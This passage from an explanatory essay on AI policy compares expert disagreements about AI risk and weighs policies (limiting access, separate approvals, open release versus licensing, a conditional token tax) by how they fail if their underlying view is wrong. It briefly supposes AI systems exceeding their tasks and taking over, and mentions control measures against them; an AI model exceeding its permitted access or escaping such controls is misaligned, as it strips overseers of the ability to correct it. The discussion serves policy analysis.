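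Claims about causes made up 29 percent of all premises but 40 percent of these root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11 percent of premises but 26 percent of root disagreements. Current facts accounted for 39 percent of premises but only 19 percent of root disagreements, and values for 17 percent of premises and 11 percent of root disagreements.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he expects other AI systems to contain a dangerous one. Yampolskiy thinks systems will keep modifying themselves and that there is no second chance after an existential disaster. Two of the optimists' main arguments were that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence and that designed machines lack the drives that evolution produces.

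Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and language models did most of the analysis. But two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them. If the finding is right, better evidence on capability and goals could narrow the dispute. Evidence may do less to settle arguments about merger, which raise the question of whether a mostly mechanical descendant counts as human. The podcast's debates about AI companions included a similar disagreement over what counts as a genuine relationship.

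### Policies that survive a mistake

Each view of the future suggests different policies, and some of these policies would do much more harm than others if the view behind them were wrong.

| Policy | View behind it | If that view is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with present harms and leave takeover for later | AI will hit a low wall | Governments have little time to prepare |
| Rely on owners to set AI's goals, and punish misuse | Machines have no aims of their own | Nothing stops a system that exceeds its task |
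| Invest in brain-computer interfaces | People and machines will merge | Patients benefit, but separate machines still pull ahead |
| Slow the development of the most capable AI | Machines will overtake people | Medicines and other benefits arrive later |

Limiting what AI systems may do makes sense under all of these views. Luuk recommends giving each system only the access its work requires, requiring separate approvals for critical actions and keeping dangerous knowledge secret. These measures protect against a highly capable system, an unreliable one and a criminal who has stolen the password to either. They make work slower and less convenient, and they do not restrain an owner who sets the permissions. Protection against owners has to come from courts, outside auditors and rules that require several people to approve the use of force.

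Security standards for implants, and a right to have implants maintained or safely removed, would help patients even if healthy people never wanted them. Practicing tasks without AI would help preserve human skills whether AI stalled or kept improving. *The enrichment paradox* calculates from its model that doing 20 percent of tasks unaided would preserve most human ability, though nobody has tested that figure across a whole economy.

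Other policies reduce one danger but increase another. If developers publish their models for anyone to run, no single company can monopolise them, but terrorists can use them. A government that licenses only a few developers can watch them more closely, but gives them great power. LeCun's belief that defenders will keep pace supports open release. Anyone who expects a single failure to be irreversible should prefer tighter control, and will then need stronger checks on the licensed companies.

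People also disagree about when to act. Amodei favours limited rules now, and stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger appears. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends postponing most work on gradual harms until people understand them better and can use powerful AI to help. *Position* argues that governments must introduce a token tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens' needs.

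A legislature could meet both concerns by passing a tax now that takes effect only if wages fall below, say, half of national income. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, which could be another trigger. The tax would never begin if AI stalled, and the law would already exist if AI replaced most workers. People would still need enough influence over the government to make it collect the tax and spend the money on them.
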